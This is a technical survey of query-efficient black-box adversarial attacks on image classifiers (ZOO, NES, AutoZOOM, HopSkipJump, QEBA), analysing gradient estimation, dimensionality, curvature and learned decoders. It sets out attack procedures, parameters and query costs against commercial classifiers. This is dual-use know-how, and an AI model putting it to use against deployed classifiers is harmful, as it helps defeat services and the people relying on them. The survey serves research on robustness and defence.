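# Learned low-dimensional projections in black-box attacks on neural networks

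## Why black-box attacks need so many queries

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a class, usually with a score for each possible class. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the image that makes the classifier return a wrong class. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute this change directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. Each submitted image is a query, and the search for a perturbation can take hundreds of thousands of queries because a photograph has hundreds of thousands of values to adjust. One remedy is a learned low-dimensional projection, a network trained beforehand to turn a short list of numbers into a full-size perturbation, so that the attacker can search over the short list instead.

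*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a classifier's output is a weighted sum of its d input values, and each value is moved by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The output then shifts by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with d even though no value moves by more than ε. In the paper's demonstration on a photograph, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the output because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average.

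Attackers must keep the perturbation within a limit, commonly an L∞ or L2 limit. An L∞ limit caps the change to any one value. With a limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, each colour value may move by about 13 of its 256 levels. An L2 limit caps the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest barely move. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen class, which is much harder when there are a thousand classes.

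The kind of output the attacker sees matters at least as much. A score-based attack uses the class scores, so it can detect even slight progress. A label-only attack (also called decision-based, boundary-based or hard-label) gets only the predicted class, which stays the same until the image crosses into another class's region. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes a different search for each. The score-based search starts from the original image and moves it towards a wrong class. The label-only search starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

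### The attack as a minimisation

Write x₀ for the original image and x for the altered one. A common formulation asks for the x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + λ · Loss(x), with every value of x between 0 and 1.

The left-hand term is the distortion, here the squared L2 length of the change. The loss measures how far the attack is from succeeding, and the weight λ sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for success. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built a loss for targeted attacks from scores alone: the logarithm of the highest score among the other classes, minus the logarithm of the target's score, with negative results set to zero. It reaches zero when the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes. A well-trained classifier tends to put nearly all its score on one class, and the logarithms keep that score from masking small changes in the others.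 Other attacks drop the distortion term, minimise the loss alone and clip the image whenever the change exceeds the perturbation limit.

An attacker who has the network's weights would follow the gradient, which consists of the d slopes of this objective, one for each value in the image. A black-box attacker has to estimate those slopes from values of the objective, which makes the attack a case of zeroth-order optimisation.

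### One coordinate at a time

ZOO, named after zeroth-order optimisation, uses the textbook estimate. Raise one value of the image by a small h, query, lower it by h, query again, and divide the difference by 2h:

gᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the objective and eᵢ is the image that is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. The estimate is accurate, but it needs two queries per value. Inception-v3, a standard classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, so d = 268,203 and one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. An attack may take hundreds of gradient steps, and a hundred would require nearly 54 million queries. A variant that compares every altered image with the same unaltered one needs d + 1 queries per gradient, which is still about half as many.

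Chen and colleagues therefore never computed a full gradient. ZOO picks 128 coordinates at a time, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, targeted ZOO attacks succeeded 96.8% of the time. Perturbations built on a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker owns, and then transferred to the attacked model succeeded 11.5% of the time at best. ZOO still needed many queries on ImageNet. It took 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries, to first get a picture of a bagel classified as a "grand piano".

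### Many coordinates at once

The other way to estimate a gradient is to change every value at the same time, at random. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with natural evolution strategies, or NES. Their attack draws n random directions u₁ … uₙ, each a full image of Gaussian noise, and computes

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σⱼ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ

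where F is the target class's score and σ is a small step, 0.001 in their experiments. Each bracket measures how much the score rises along one direction. The sum weights every direction by its rise, so that helpful directions count for more and harmful ones count in reverse. The attack then moves each value of the image by a fixed amount in the direction that g indicates, clips the result to the L∞ limit and starts again.

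A step now takes two queries per direction, whatever the size of the image. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) makes this point for full-resolution document pages, where probing one pixel at a time is impractical. NES needed far fewer queries than its predecessors. Against Inception-v3, on 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes and an L∞ limit of 0.05, it succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries. The estimator is still standard, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same formula for the attack it defends against. The paper also describes random search, a simpler related method that tries a random change and keeps it if the loss falls.

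Attacks need far more queries when the model returns labels without scores. In the label-only version of NES, the attacker queries 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and uses how highly the target class ranks among the returned labels in place of the missing score. Each evaluation of the objective therefore takes 50 queries instead of one. The attack succeeded 90% of the time and needed a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times the median for the score-based version.

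### Why the number of steps grows with the image

A step in a random direction takes few queries, but most of it is wasted because the direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. In d dimensions, the squared components of a random unit vector add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. This is true for any set of perpendicular axes, including one with an axis along the gradient. The component along the gradient, which is also the cosine of the angle between the two directions, is therefore typically about 1/√d. For d = 268,203, the cosine is about 0.002, which corresponds to an angle of 89.9 degrees. Averaging q directions raises the cosine only to about √(q/d) while q is small compared with d, so a hundred directions reach 0.02, and reaching 0.1 takes about 2,700.

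*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fact in terms of noise. A single-direction Gaussian estimate is right on average, but its expected squared length is d + 2 times that of the true gradient. Nearly all the excess lies in useless directions, so the attacker has to take small steps and let the errors cancel.

The high dimension that makes black-box attacks need so many queries also makes the perturbations small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at an L2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, and that one gradient step finds them. A step in a random direction makes only 1/√d as much progress per unit of length as a step along the gradient. If the network behaves roughly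 linearly, a random step would need a length of about ‖x‖, as large as the image itself, to have the same effect.

In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied zeroth-order methods that minimize convex functions, which have a single valley, by reading two function values per step. After T steps in d dimensions, the remaining error is of order √(d/T), compared with 1/√T for a method that uses noisy but unbiased gradients. Reaching a fixed error ε therefore takes about d/ε² steps, compared with 1/ε² for the gradient method. Duchi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method of this kind can avoid the factor d in the worst case.

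A similar rate holds for neural networks, which are not convex, but it only guarantees that the gradient becomes small on average. Li and colleagues give the rate as √(d/(qT)) for T steps with q directions per step. Using more directions per step therefore reduces the number of steps needed, but the total number of queries, which is proportional to qT, still grows in proportion to d.

Real attacks need far fewer queries than this worst case. Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.1 would take 100·d steps, about 27 million for an Inception-v3 image, but NES needed a median of 11,550 queries. One reason is that an attack can stop as soon as the label changes, long before the optimisation has converged, and a crude gradient is often enough for that. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest by coin toss, so that about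 60% were right, and a single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. Zeroth-order training of language models does not follow the rate either. Li and colleagues found that about 50 directions per step were enough for models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. That result concerns a model's weights, not an image's pixels, but it is a reason not to treat √(d/T) as a forecast. The rate gives a reason to expect that a smaller d will reduce the number of queries, but it does not show by how much.

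### What a query costs

In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance, as Ilyas and colleagues noted when they introduced NES. At that price, a median score-based attack costs about $28, one full coordinate-wise gradient about $1,290, and a median label-only attack about $6,500. Services also limit how fast customers can send queries, and *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) adds that a model may lock out a user who queries too often. An attack also sends thousands of near-copies of one picture, which an operator can look for.

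Defenders try to raise the number of queries further. Javeri and colleagues alter the scores a model returns without changing the predicted class, so that the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one. They designed this as an alternative to adding random noise, which an attacker can average out with more queries.

### Searching fewer numbers

The worst-case factor of d rests on the assumption that the gradient could point in any direction. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator under that assumption, then showed that the assumption is false for images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can use one estimate for each tile of pixels, which involves no learning. Successive steps also have similar gradients, so the attacker can reuse old estimates. On the images where NES succeeded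 in untargeted L∞ attacks, reusing old estimates cut the average from 1,735 queries to 1,214, and adding the tiles cut it to 703.

ZOO had already exploited the same regularity by writing the perturbation as D(z), where z is a list of k numbers, k is smaller than d, and D is a fixed rule that expands z to full size. The attacker minimises

‖D(z)‖² + λ · Loss(x₀ + D(z))

over z alone. The photograph keeps its full resolution, and only the perturbation has fewer degrees of freedom. Chen and colleagues let z be a 32 × 32 colour image and let D enlarge it by interpolation, so that k = 3,072, about 87 times smaller than d. Untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 then succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 384,000 queries, with about three times the distortion of an attack that used the weights. The bagel was one of the failures: in the 32 × 32 space ZOO could not find even an untargeted attack on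 it. The grand piano came only after the attack had enlarged the space in stages, to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. Without the staging, the search found nothing in the same 20,000 steps. That is a single image, but it shows the risk on each side: a small space may contain no adversarial perturbation, and a large one may take too long to search.

A learned projection replaces the fixed rule with part of an autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image to a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both to make the rebuilt images as close as possible to the originals, usually measured by average squared difference. The space of possible codes is called the latent space.

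Suppose every training image is a 10 × 10 grid with one bright vertical bar. Each image has 100 values, but the bar's position and brightness describe it completely, so a good autoencoder needs a code of only two numbers. An attacker who keeps the decoder and searches over those two numbers can estimate a full gradient with 4 queries instead of 200. However, the decoder produces only bars or similar patterns. The attacker needs far fewer queries if the classifier is vulnerable to those patterns, but the search will fail regardless of the number of queries if the classifier is vulnerable only to scattered dots.

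Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) cited the √(d/T) rate in *AutoZOOM* as their reason for using such a decoder in a black-box attack. If the rate held with k in place of d, and the smaller space contained equally good perturbations, the number of steps would fall by a factor of d/k. The second condition is harder to meet, because a smaller space helps only if it contains enough of the true gradient. A saving would not by itself show that training the decoder was worthwhile, because plain enlargement also reduces d to k and needs no training.

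## AutoZOOM, which searches through a decoder

AutoZOOM, by Tu and colleagues, changes ZOO in two ways. It estimates slopes along random directions instead of one coordinate at a time, and it offers a trained decoder as an alternative to plain enlargement. Tu and colleagues reported that it cuts the mean number of queries by at least 93%. Most of that reduction came from the random directions, because the ZOO attacks in the comparison already searched a reduced space of the same size.

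### The search, step by step

The objective is the same as in ZOO, except that the decoder D may now be a trained network:

f(z) = ‖D(z)‖² + λ · Loss(x₀ + D(z))

One step of the attack runs as follows.

1. Draw a random direction u, a list of k numbers whose squares add up to 1.
2. Query the classifier on x₀ + D(z) and on x₀ + D(z + βu), where β is a small step.
3. Compute the estimate g = b · [f(z + βu) − f(z)] / β · u, where b is a scaling factor.
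4. Pass g to Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, and let it update z.

The attacker does not need the decoder's derivatives, because the two queries measure the decoder and the classifier together. The attack can use several directions by averaging q such estimates. They all share the query at the current point, so a step takes q + 1 queries, compared with 2q for the two-sided formula in NES.

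AutoZOOM uses a single direction until the image first fools the classifier, so each step takes two queries, compared with 256 for ZOO. It then has to shrink the distortion. A rough gradient estimate is less useful for this, so the attack can switch to more directions. On ImageNet, raising the number of directions, q, above 1 at this stage lowered the final distortion, and the benefit levelled off at q = 4. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits, using one direction throughout gave distortions similar to ZOO's.

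The weight λ starts at 0.1, 1 or 10. Every 100 steps (1,000 on ImageNet), the attack multiplies λ by ten if it has not yet succeeded and halves it otherwise. At the first success, it resets λ and Adam's running averages, which Tu and colleagues found reduces distortion. When the query budget runs out, the attacker keeps the least distorted image that fooled the classifier.

### The two decoders

The simpler decoder is a resizer, which enlarges a small image by bilinear interpolation, as ZOO does. The other decoder comes from a convolutional autoencoder, a network whose layers compute each output value from a small patch of the layer before. Its codes are also small images, so each number in z controls one patch of the perturbation, much as with the resizer.

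| Dataset | Values in the image (d) | Values searched (k) | d/k | Images that trained the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 196 | 4 | 50,000 digits from MNIST8M, a larger digit collection |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 16 | 9,900 images from the test set |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 3,072 | 87 | about 9,000 photographs from ten classes |

The MNIST decoder has three layers: a convolution with 16 filters, a layer that doubles the height and width by copying each pixel, and a final convolution. The CIFAR-10 decoder doubles them twice. On ImageNet, the last enlargement, from 128 × 128 to 299 × 299, uses bilinear interpolation followed by one more convolution, so training shapes only part of the enlargement there.

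The decoder is trained only to reproduce images, without using the classifier or any perturbations, yet the attack uses its output as a perturbation. Tu and colleagues justified this with an observation, drawn from Goodfellow and colleagues, that successful perturbations often contain a faint pattern resembling the target class. Tu and colleagues call this pattern a "shadow". A decoder that has learned the shapes of digits or animals might produce such shadows easily. The argument is plausible for targeted attacks, but a squared-error objective mostly rewards getting large areas of colour right, and the classifier may be sensitive to something else.

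*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder on the most important components of a surrogate model's gradients instead of on images. This training data is more directly related to the perturbation the attacker wants to produce, but the attacker needs a surrogate model, which AutoZOOM does not require.

However, AutoZOOM's attacker needs suitable images to train the autoencoder, and the experiments used images close to the ones being attacked. On ImageNet, the training images came from the same ten classes as every attacked image and every target class, so learned projections should help there if they help at all. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder was trained on all but 100 of the test images, and the attacked images came from the remaining 100. An attacker facing an unfamiliar commercial classifier may have no images so close to the classifier's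 data.

### How accurate the gradient estimate is

AutoZOOM's one theorem bounds the error of the averaged estimate ḡ. If the gradient ∇f changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the expected squared error satisfies

E‖ḡ − ∇f‖² ≤ 4 · [b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d²] · ‖∇f‖² + (2q + 1)/q · b²β²L²

Here d is the number of values being searched, so with a decoder k takes its place. The last term shrinks to almost nothing when β is small. In the bracket, b²/(dq) is the noise from using few directions, which grows with b, and (b − d)²/d² is the penalty for an estimate that is too short, which falls as b rises towards d. The bracket is smallest at

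b* = dq / (2q + d)

which is close to q when q is much smaller than d. Tu and colleagues therefore set b = q.

Substituting b* turns the bracket into (q + d)/(2q + d), so the bound becomes 4(q + d)/(2q + d) times ‖∇f‖². This is just under 4‖∇f‖² with one direction and 3,072 values, and it falls only to 2‖∇f‖² even with unlimited directions. An attacker who sent no queries and guessed that the gradient was zero would have an error of exactly ‖∇f‖². The bound therefore offers a way to choose b, but it does not show that the estimate is more accurate than guessing zero.

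The estimate is in fact slightly better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), a paper on training language models from function values alone, gives the exact expected squared length of an estimate of this kind: with b = d and negligible β, it is (d + q − 1)/q times that of the true gradient. Since the estimate is also right on average at that scaling, the exact error follows for any b. The best choice is b = dq/(d + q − 1), and the error is then

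(d − 1)/(d + q − 1) · ‖∇f‖²

For 3,072 values, one direction removes about 0.03% of the squared error and four directions remove about 0.13%. The exact formula matches b = q when q is small. It differs from the theorem when q is very large, because the theorem's b* approaches d/2 while the correct scaling approaches d, but AutoZOOM never uses that many directions.

The choice of b probably had little influence on the published results, because all the experiments used Adam. Adam divides its average of past gradients by a measure of their typical size, so a constant factor in every estimate cancels almost completely.

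An estimate that is 99.97% wrong can still guide an attack because its component along the true gradient is never negative. For small β, g equals b times the slope along u, times u, so that component is proportional to the slope squared. Over many steps these components add up, while the errors point in unrelated directions and tend to cancel.

### Where the savings came from

For each dataset, Tu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 test images that the classifier got right. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked each image nine times, once for every wrong class. On ImageNet, they attacked Inception-v3 with a random target for each photograph. They tested each estimator with each decoder, searching the same number of values in all four combinations. The table gives the mean number of queries to the first success, with λ starting at 10.

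| Dataset | ZOO, resizer | ZOO, trained decoder | AutoZOOM, resizer | AutoZOOM, trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13,325 | 12,102 | 612 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,015 | 4,893 | 624 | 259 |
| ImageNet | 2,226,405 | 1,588,920 | 14,229 | 13,525 |

When both attacks used the resizer, AutoZOOM's random-direction estimator cut queries relative to ZOO by a factor of 22 on MNIST, 16 on CIFAR-10 and 156 on ImageNet. Much of the saving comes from using fewer queries per step. ZOO sends 256 queries before its first update, while AutoZOOM with the trained decoder averaged 259 queries for an entire CIFAR-10 attack. On ImageNet the two attacks took a similar number of steps, roughly 8,700 for ZOO and 7,100 for AutoZOOM, but each ZOO step used 128 times as many queries. On the small datasets ZOO took fewer steps, about 50 on MNIST against AutoZOOM's 300, but still used far more queries in total.

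On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the published query reductions are measured against ZOO with λ starting at 0.1, but ZOO needs about 60% fewer queries when λ starts at 10. The largest published reductions on those datasets, 98.6% and 99.0%, therefore include a gain from changing λ. They would be 96.2% and 97.4% if λ started at 10 for both attacks. The 93% figure is unaffected because it compares attacks with the same λ. On ImageNet, AutoZOOM's first successes had about three times the distortion of ZOO's, but it still needed over 99% fewer queries when both attacks had to reach the same distortion. The means exclude failures, which counts against AutoZOOM because ZOO failed on 24% of the photographs and AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them.

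To measure the effect of searching fewer dimensions, Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM with the trained decoder and again without one, searching all d dimensions. The decoder saved roughly 35 to 40% of the queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and, by their account, at least 95% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is a minimum because the attack without a decoder never succeeded within its budget of 200,000 queries. It is also approximate, since the decoder version's mean of 13,525 queries is 93% below that budget.

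This comparison changes two things at once, since the decoder both shrinks the search space and uses what it learned in training. If 259 queries on CIFAR-10 represent a saving of 35 to 40%, the full-size attack needed about 400 to 430. The resizer, which searched the same 192 values as the trained decoder, needed 624. If the two experiments used comparable images, shrinking the CIFAR-10 space without learning made the attack need more queries than not shrinking it. By the same arithmetic, the full-size attack on MNIST needed about 790 to 850 queries, so the resizer's 612 was a modest improvement.

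On ImageNet, the resizer alone cuts the number of queries from more than 200,000 to 14,229, which is nearly the whole reduction. But a full-size search of ImageNet photographs can also work. NES searched the full-size space of the same classifier and needed a median of 11,550 queries. The two results are not directly comparable, because NES worked under an L∞ limit, drew its targets from all the classes and averaged many directions per step. Still, they suggest that AutoZOOM's full-size run failed partly because it used only one direction per step and the same learning rate for every attack.

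Replacing the resizer with the trained decoder cut AutoZOOM's queries by 17% on MNIST, 58% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet. The ImageNet difference is small for a sample of 50 attacks, and the paper reports no measure of spread. When λ started at 0.1, the savings fell to 2% on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10.

Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from larger steps. The same change in z can produce a larger perturbation through one decoder than another, and an attack that takes larger steps will reach the target class sooner but with more distortion. The results fit this explanation. With λ starting at 10, the trained decoder's first successes on CIFAR-10 had about a quarter more distortion than the resizer's. When the attacks had to get below a fixed distortion, the order reversed, and the trained decoder needed a mean of 991 queries against the resizer's 835. The order also reversed slightly on MNIST.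 Tu and colleagues attribute these reversals to harder images that only the trained decoder could bring under the limit, which raised its average. With λ starting at 1, the trained decoder kept its lead, needing 346 queries on CIFAR-10 against the resizer's 1,006.

Although the "Auto" in AutoZOOM stands for autoencoder, the AutoZOOM paper describes the trained decoder's advantage as sometimes marginal. It recommends the resizer for testing a model's robustness, because the resizer is easy to set up and needs no training. The paper leaves open whether better autoencoders would help more. Later retests, covered in the section on TREMBA, gave considerably less favorable results for AutoZOOM as a whole.

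### Why the saving is smaller than d/k

AutoZOOM's decoders reduced the number of values searched by a factor of 4 on MNIST, 16 on CIFAR-10 and 87 on ImageNet. The number of queries did not fall in proportion on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it dropped by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.7 on both. On ImageNet it dropped by a factor of at least 15, and a proportional drop of 87 is possible because nobody knows how many queries the full-size attack would have needed.

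The absolute query counts are also hard to reconcile with queries growing in proportion to dimension. Untargeted AutoZOOM attacks through the resizer succeeded after a mean of 86 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,695 on ImageNet. Measuring one full gradient in the reduced spaces, which means trying every direction once, would take 193 and 3,073 queries, respectively.

The proportional rate is nevertheless correct as a worst case. Duchi and colleagues proved it for convex functions, and *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) proves it for smooth nonconvex functions, even for randomized algorithms with exact function values. Xia and Yuan's proof constructs a function with a long sequence of stages. Each stage has its own hidden direction, which takes on the order of d queries to find, and the earlier stages reveal nothing useful about the later ones.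 An attack would need the full d-fold increase in queries only if the classifier's loss resembled this construction.

#### Curvature and effective rank

Ordinary functions are easier because they lack curvature. If the function is flat in the directions perpendicular to the gradient, the part of a random step that lies in those directions does no harm. If the function curves upwards there, that part of the step raises its value and cancels some of the gain, so the attacker has to take smaller steps.

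The Hessian H, the table of the function's second derivatives, makes this precise. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions, and its trace Tr(H) is their sum. Suppose the gradient is g and the attacker moves by η times the slope along a random Gaussian direction a. The expected change in the function is then at most

−η · ‖g‖² + ½η² · (‖g‖² · Tr(H) + 2gᵀHg)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is how much curvature reduces that gain. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, write L for the largest curvature and assume that the trace is at most L·E. The best step size is then 1/(L(E + 2)), and the expected decrease per step is ‖g‖²/(2L(E + 2)). With the true gradient, the decrease is ‖g‖²/(2L). Random directions are therefore slower by a factor of E + 2, which does not involve the dimension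 d.

E is largest, at d, when the function curves equally in every direction, and the worst-case rate then applies. If the function curved equally in 100 of an ImageNet photograph's 268,203 directions and was flat in the rest, E would be 100, and the attack would need about 2,700 times fewer queries than in the worst case. Peng and colleagues proved that a simple two-query method, which accepts a step only if the function falls, needs on the order of E·T queries, where T is roughly the number of steps that ordinary gradient descent would take. They also proved that no randomised method can do better by more than a constant factor as long as E·T is at most d.

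In one test on artificial functions with 100,000 variables and E = 4, the plain two-query method reached the target after 38 queries, while estimating every coordinate's slope in turn took 600,001. ZOO avoids the worst of this inefficiency because it never measures a whole gradient, but the difference helps explain why random directions were the larger of AutoZOOM's two improvements.

Li and colleagues define a closely related quantity, the effective rank, as the trace of the Hessian divided by its largest eigenvalue. In *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the sum of the absolute values of the curvatures and call it an effective dimension. It stays bounded however large d becomes if the i-th largest curvature shrinks faster than 1/i. They cite adversarial images as a case the older theory cannot explain, since a few hundred steps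 can be enough to find one. Their results for general non-convex functions still contain a term proportional to d, but it matters less at high accuracy.

Experiments on training language models show the same pattern as AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* tuned models with up to 66 billion weights using only function values. Tuning only a small fraction of the weights was not substantially faster. The paper attributes this to the slowdown depending on the effective rank, which the restriction barely changes. Few direct measurements of that rank exist because they require a lot of computation. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, Peng and colleagues reported an effective rank below 15,000 during tuning.

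#### Curvature with respect to the image

Those results concern a model's weights, but an attacker changes the image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) computed the curvature of a classifier's loss with respect to its input, averaged over 100 test images, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They measured how the gradient changes over a finite distance around each image, because many networks are piecewise linear and have little or no curvature at a single point. This measurement is also more relevant to an attack, which moves a finite distance. Only a few of the curvature's 3,072 eigenvalues were large. As a result, a network behaves almost like a linear classifier along most random directions, according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of adversarial robustness.

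A good explanation for the small reduction in queries on CIFAR-10 is that the full-size attack's query count already depended on a few curved directions rather than all 3,072, so removing thousands of nearly flat ones barely changed it. This explanation remains partly untested, because nobody in this work measured the effective rank for the classifiers and objectives that AutoZOOM attacked. An attacker also can't use it to predict the number of queries beforehand. Li and colleagues point out that the effective rank takes a lot of computation to find even for someone who has the model, and the methods that Peng and colleagues analyse need E as an input.

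Liu and colleagues make a different low-rank argument, based on the number of classes. A classifier with C classes has C output scores, so every gradient an attacker could want is a combination of the C gradients of those scores. On CIFAR-10, these gradients span at most 10 dimensions of the 3,072-dimensional input space. However, the 10 directions change from image to image, and the attacker does not know them. A decoder has to be fixed before the attack begins, so it helps only if the relevant directions are similar across many images and models. Liu and colleagues assume they are similar enough across models for a surrogate's gradients to be useful.

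#### What a smaller space has to contain

The curvature calculation also gives a condition for a smaller space to help. Take a linear decoder that preserves lengths. Let the captured share ρ be the length of the part of the gradient that lies inside the searched space, divided by the gradient's full length, and let E′ be the curvature budget inside that space. The expected decrease per step becomes

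ρ² · ‖g‖² / (2L(E′ + 2))

The smaller space is faster only if ρ² is greater than (E′ + 2)/(E + 2), so it must keep a larger proportion of the squared gradient than of the curvature. A space chosen at random does not meet this condition because it keeps, on average, a proportion k/d of both, and the loss of gradient cancels the benefit of having fewer dimensions. The predicted savings of 4, 16 and 87 assume the worst possible curvature and a gradient that lies entirely inside the decoder's range.

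For natural images, it may be difficult for a decoder to keep the gradient while discarding the curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. A decoder that captures most of the gradient will therefore tend to capture much of the strongest curvature.

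## QEBA and NonLinear-BA, which show when a smaller space helps

Tu and colleagues did not measure how much of the gradient AutoZOOM's decoders captured. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) derives a formula for how this share affects the accuracy of a gradient estimate from a given number of queries. Its query-efficient boundary-based attack uses only the model's predicted labels. Because the attack keeps the search procedure of HopSkipJump, an earlier label-only attack, and changes only the space from which it draws random directions, it tests the effect of a smaller space more cleanly than AutoZOOM does.

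### Estimating a gradient from labels

When an image lies on the boundary between two classes, about half of all small changes alter its label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) relies on this fact. Suppose the attacker wants a picture that looks like a particular cat but gets the label "fish". The attack starts from any picture of a fish and moves it towards the cat in rounds, each with three stages.

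1. Find the boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint between the current image and the cat, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. For an L2 attack on a 224 × 224 photograph, HopSkipJump's stopping rule takes about 26 queries.
2. Estimate the gradient there. The attacker draws B random directions u₁ … u_B, each of length 1, and queries x + δuⱼ for each one, where δ is a small step. Let φⱼ be +1 if the label is still "fish" and −1 if it is not. The estimate is g = (1/B) · Σⱼ φⱼuⱼ.
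3. Step along g, away from the boundary and into the "fish" region. In round t, the first step to try is the distance to the cat divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the classifier returns "fish".

Directions that lose the label are as useful as those that keep it, because the attacker reverses their sign before counting them. The older Boundary Attack discarded them. *GSBA^K* (2025), a score-based attack that also estimates gradients at boundary points, weights each direction by the scores instead of by ±1. It too produced larger perturbations when it ignored the directions that lost the label.

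On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier, HopSkipJump's targeted attacks reached a median L2 distance of 38.8 after 5,000 queries and 11.0 after 20,000, compared with 82.9 and 40.9 for the Boundary Attack. A distance of 11 is about 7 of the 256 levels per colour value. Chen and colleagues used 100 directions in the first round and more in later ones, so the second stage takes most of the queries. It is also the stage that high dimension makes harder, and an image of this size has d = 150,528 values.

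### Three smaller spaces

QEBA draws a random list v of k numbers and expands it to a full-size direction u = Wv. The k columns of the fixed matrix W are full-size patterns, ideally perpendicular to one another and of length 1. In the experiments k was 9,408, a sixteenth of d. (Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, later proved that an optimal scale exists.) Li and colleagues tried three sets of patterns:

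- **Resized noise.** The attacker draws noise on a 56 × 56 grid in three colours and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, as AutoZOOM's resizer does.
- **Low frequencies.** The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. The attacker gives random weights to the 56 × 56 lowest frequencies in each colour and sets the others to zero, which produces smooth, blotchy noise.
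- **Principal components.** Li and colleagues computed gradients from five surrogate models on 280,000 images. They then extracted the 9,408 perpendicular patterns that account for as much of the variation in those gradients as possible.

The first two need no training. The third learns its patterns from data but is still linear, so comparing the three shows what learning adds when the number of dimensions is the same.

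Unlike AutoZOOM, QEBA uses the smaller space only to choose directions. The perturbation also contains what is left of the fish picture, which need not lie in that space and shrinks each time the attacker moves back towards the cat. If the space is badly chosen, the attacker therefore still has an adversarial image, though one far from the original, whereas ZOO found none for the bagel.

### How accurate the estimate is

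Let aⱼ be the component of uⱼ along the true gradient, which we scale to length 1. If δ is small enough, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, so the label gives the sign of aⱼ. The accuracy of the estimate then follows in four steps.

1. Since φⱼ is the sign of aⱼ, each φⱼaⱼ equals |aⱼ|. The component of g along the true gradient is therefore the average of the |aⱼ|.
2. If the B directions are perpendicular to one another, g has length 1/√B. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.
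3. Dividing the component by the length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is √B times the average |aⱼ|.
4. For directions from the whole image space, aⱼ² averages 1/d and |aⱼ| averages c/√d, where c is about 0.80. For directions from a k-dimensional subspace, only the part of the gradient inside it counts. That part has length ρ, so |aⱼ| averages cρ/√k.

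The result is

expected cosine = c · ρ · √(B/k)

The value of c depends slightly on k but always lies between 2/π, about 0.64, and 1. Li and colleagues proved that the formula holds in the limit of very small δ. With a larger δ, the curvature of the boundary can give the wrong sign for directions nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Their theorem also bounds the resulting loss.

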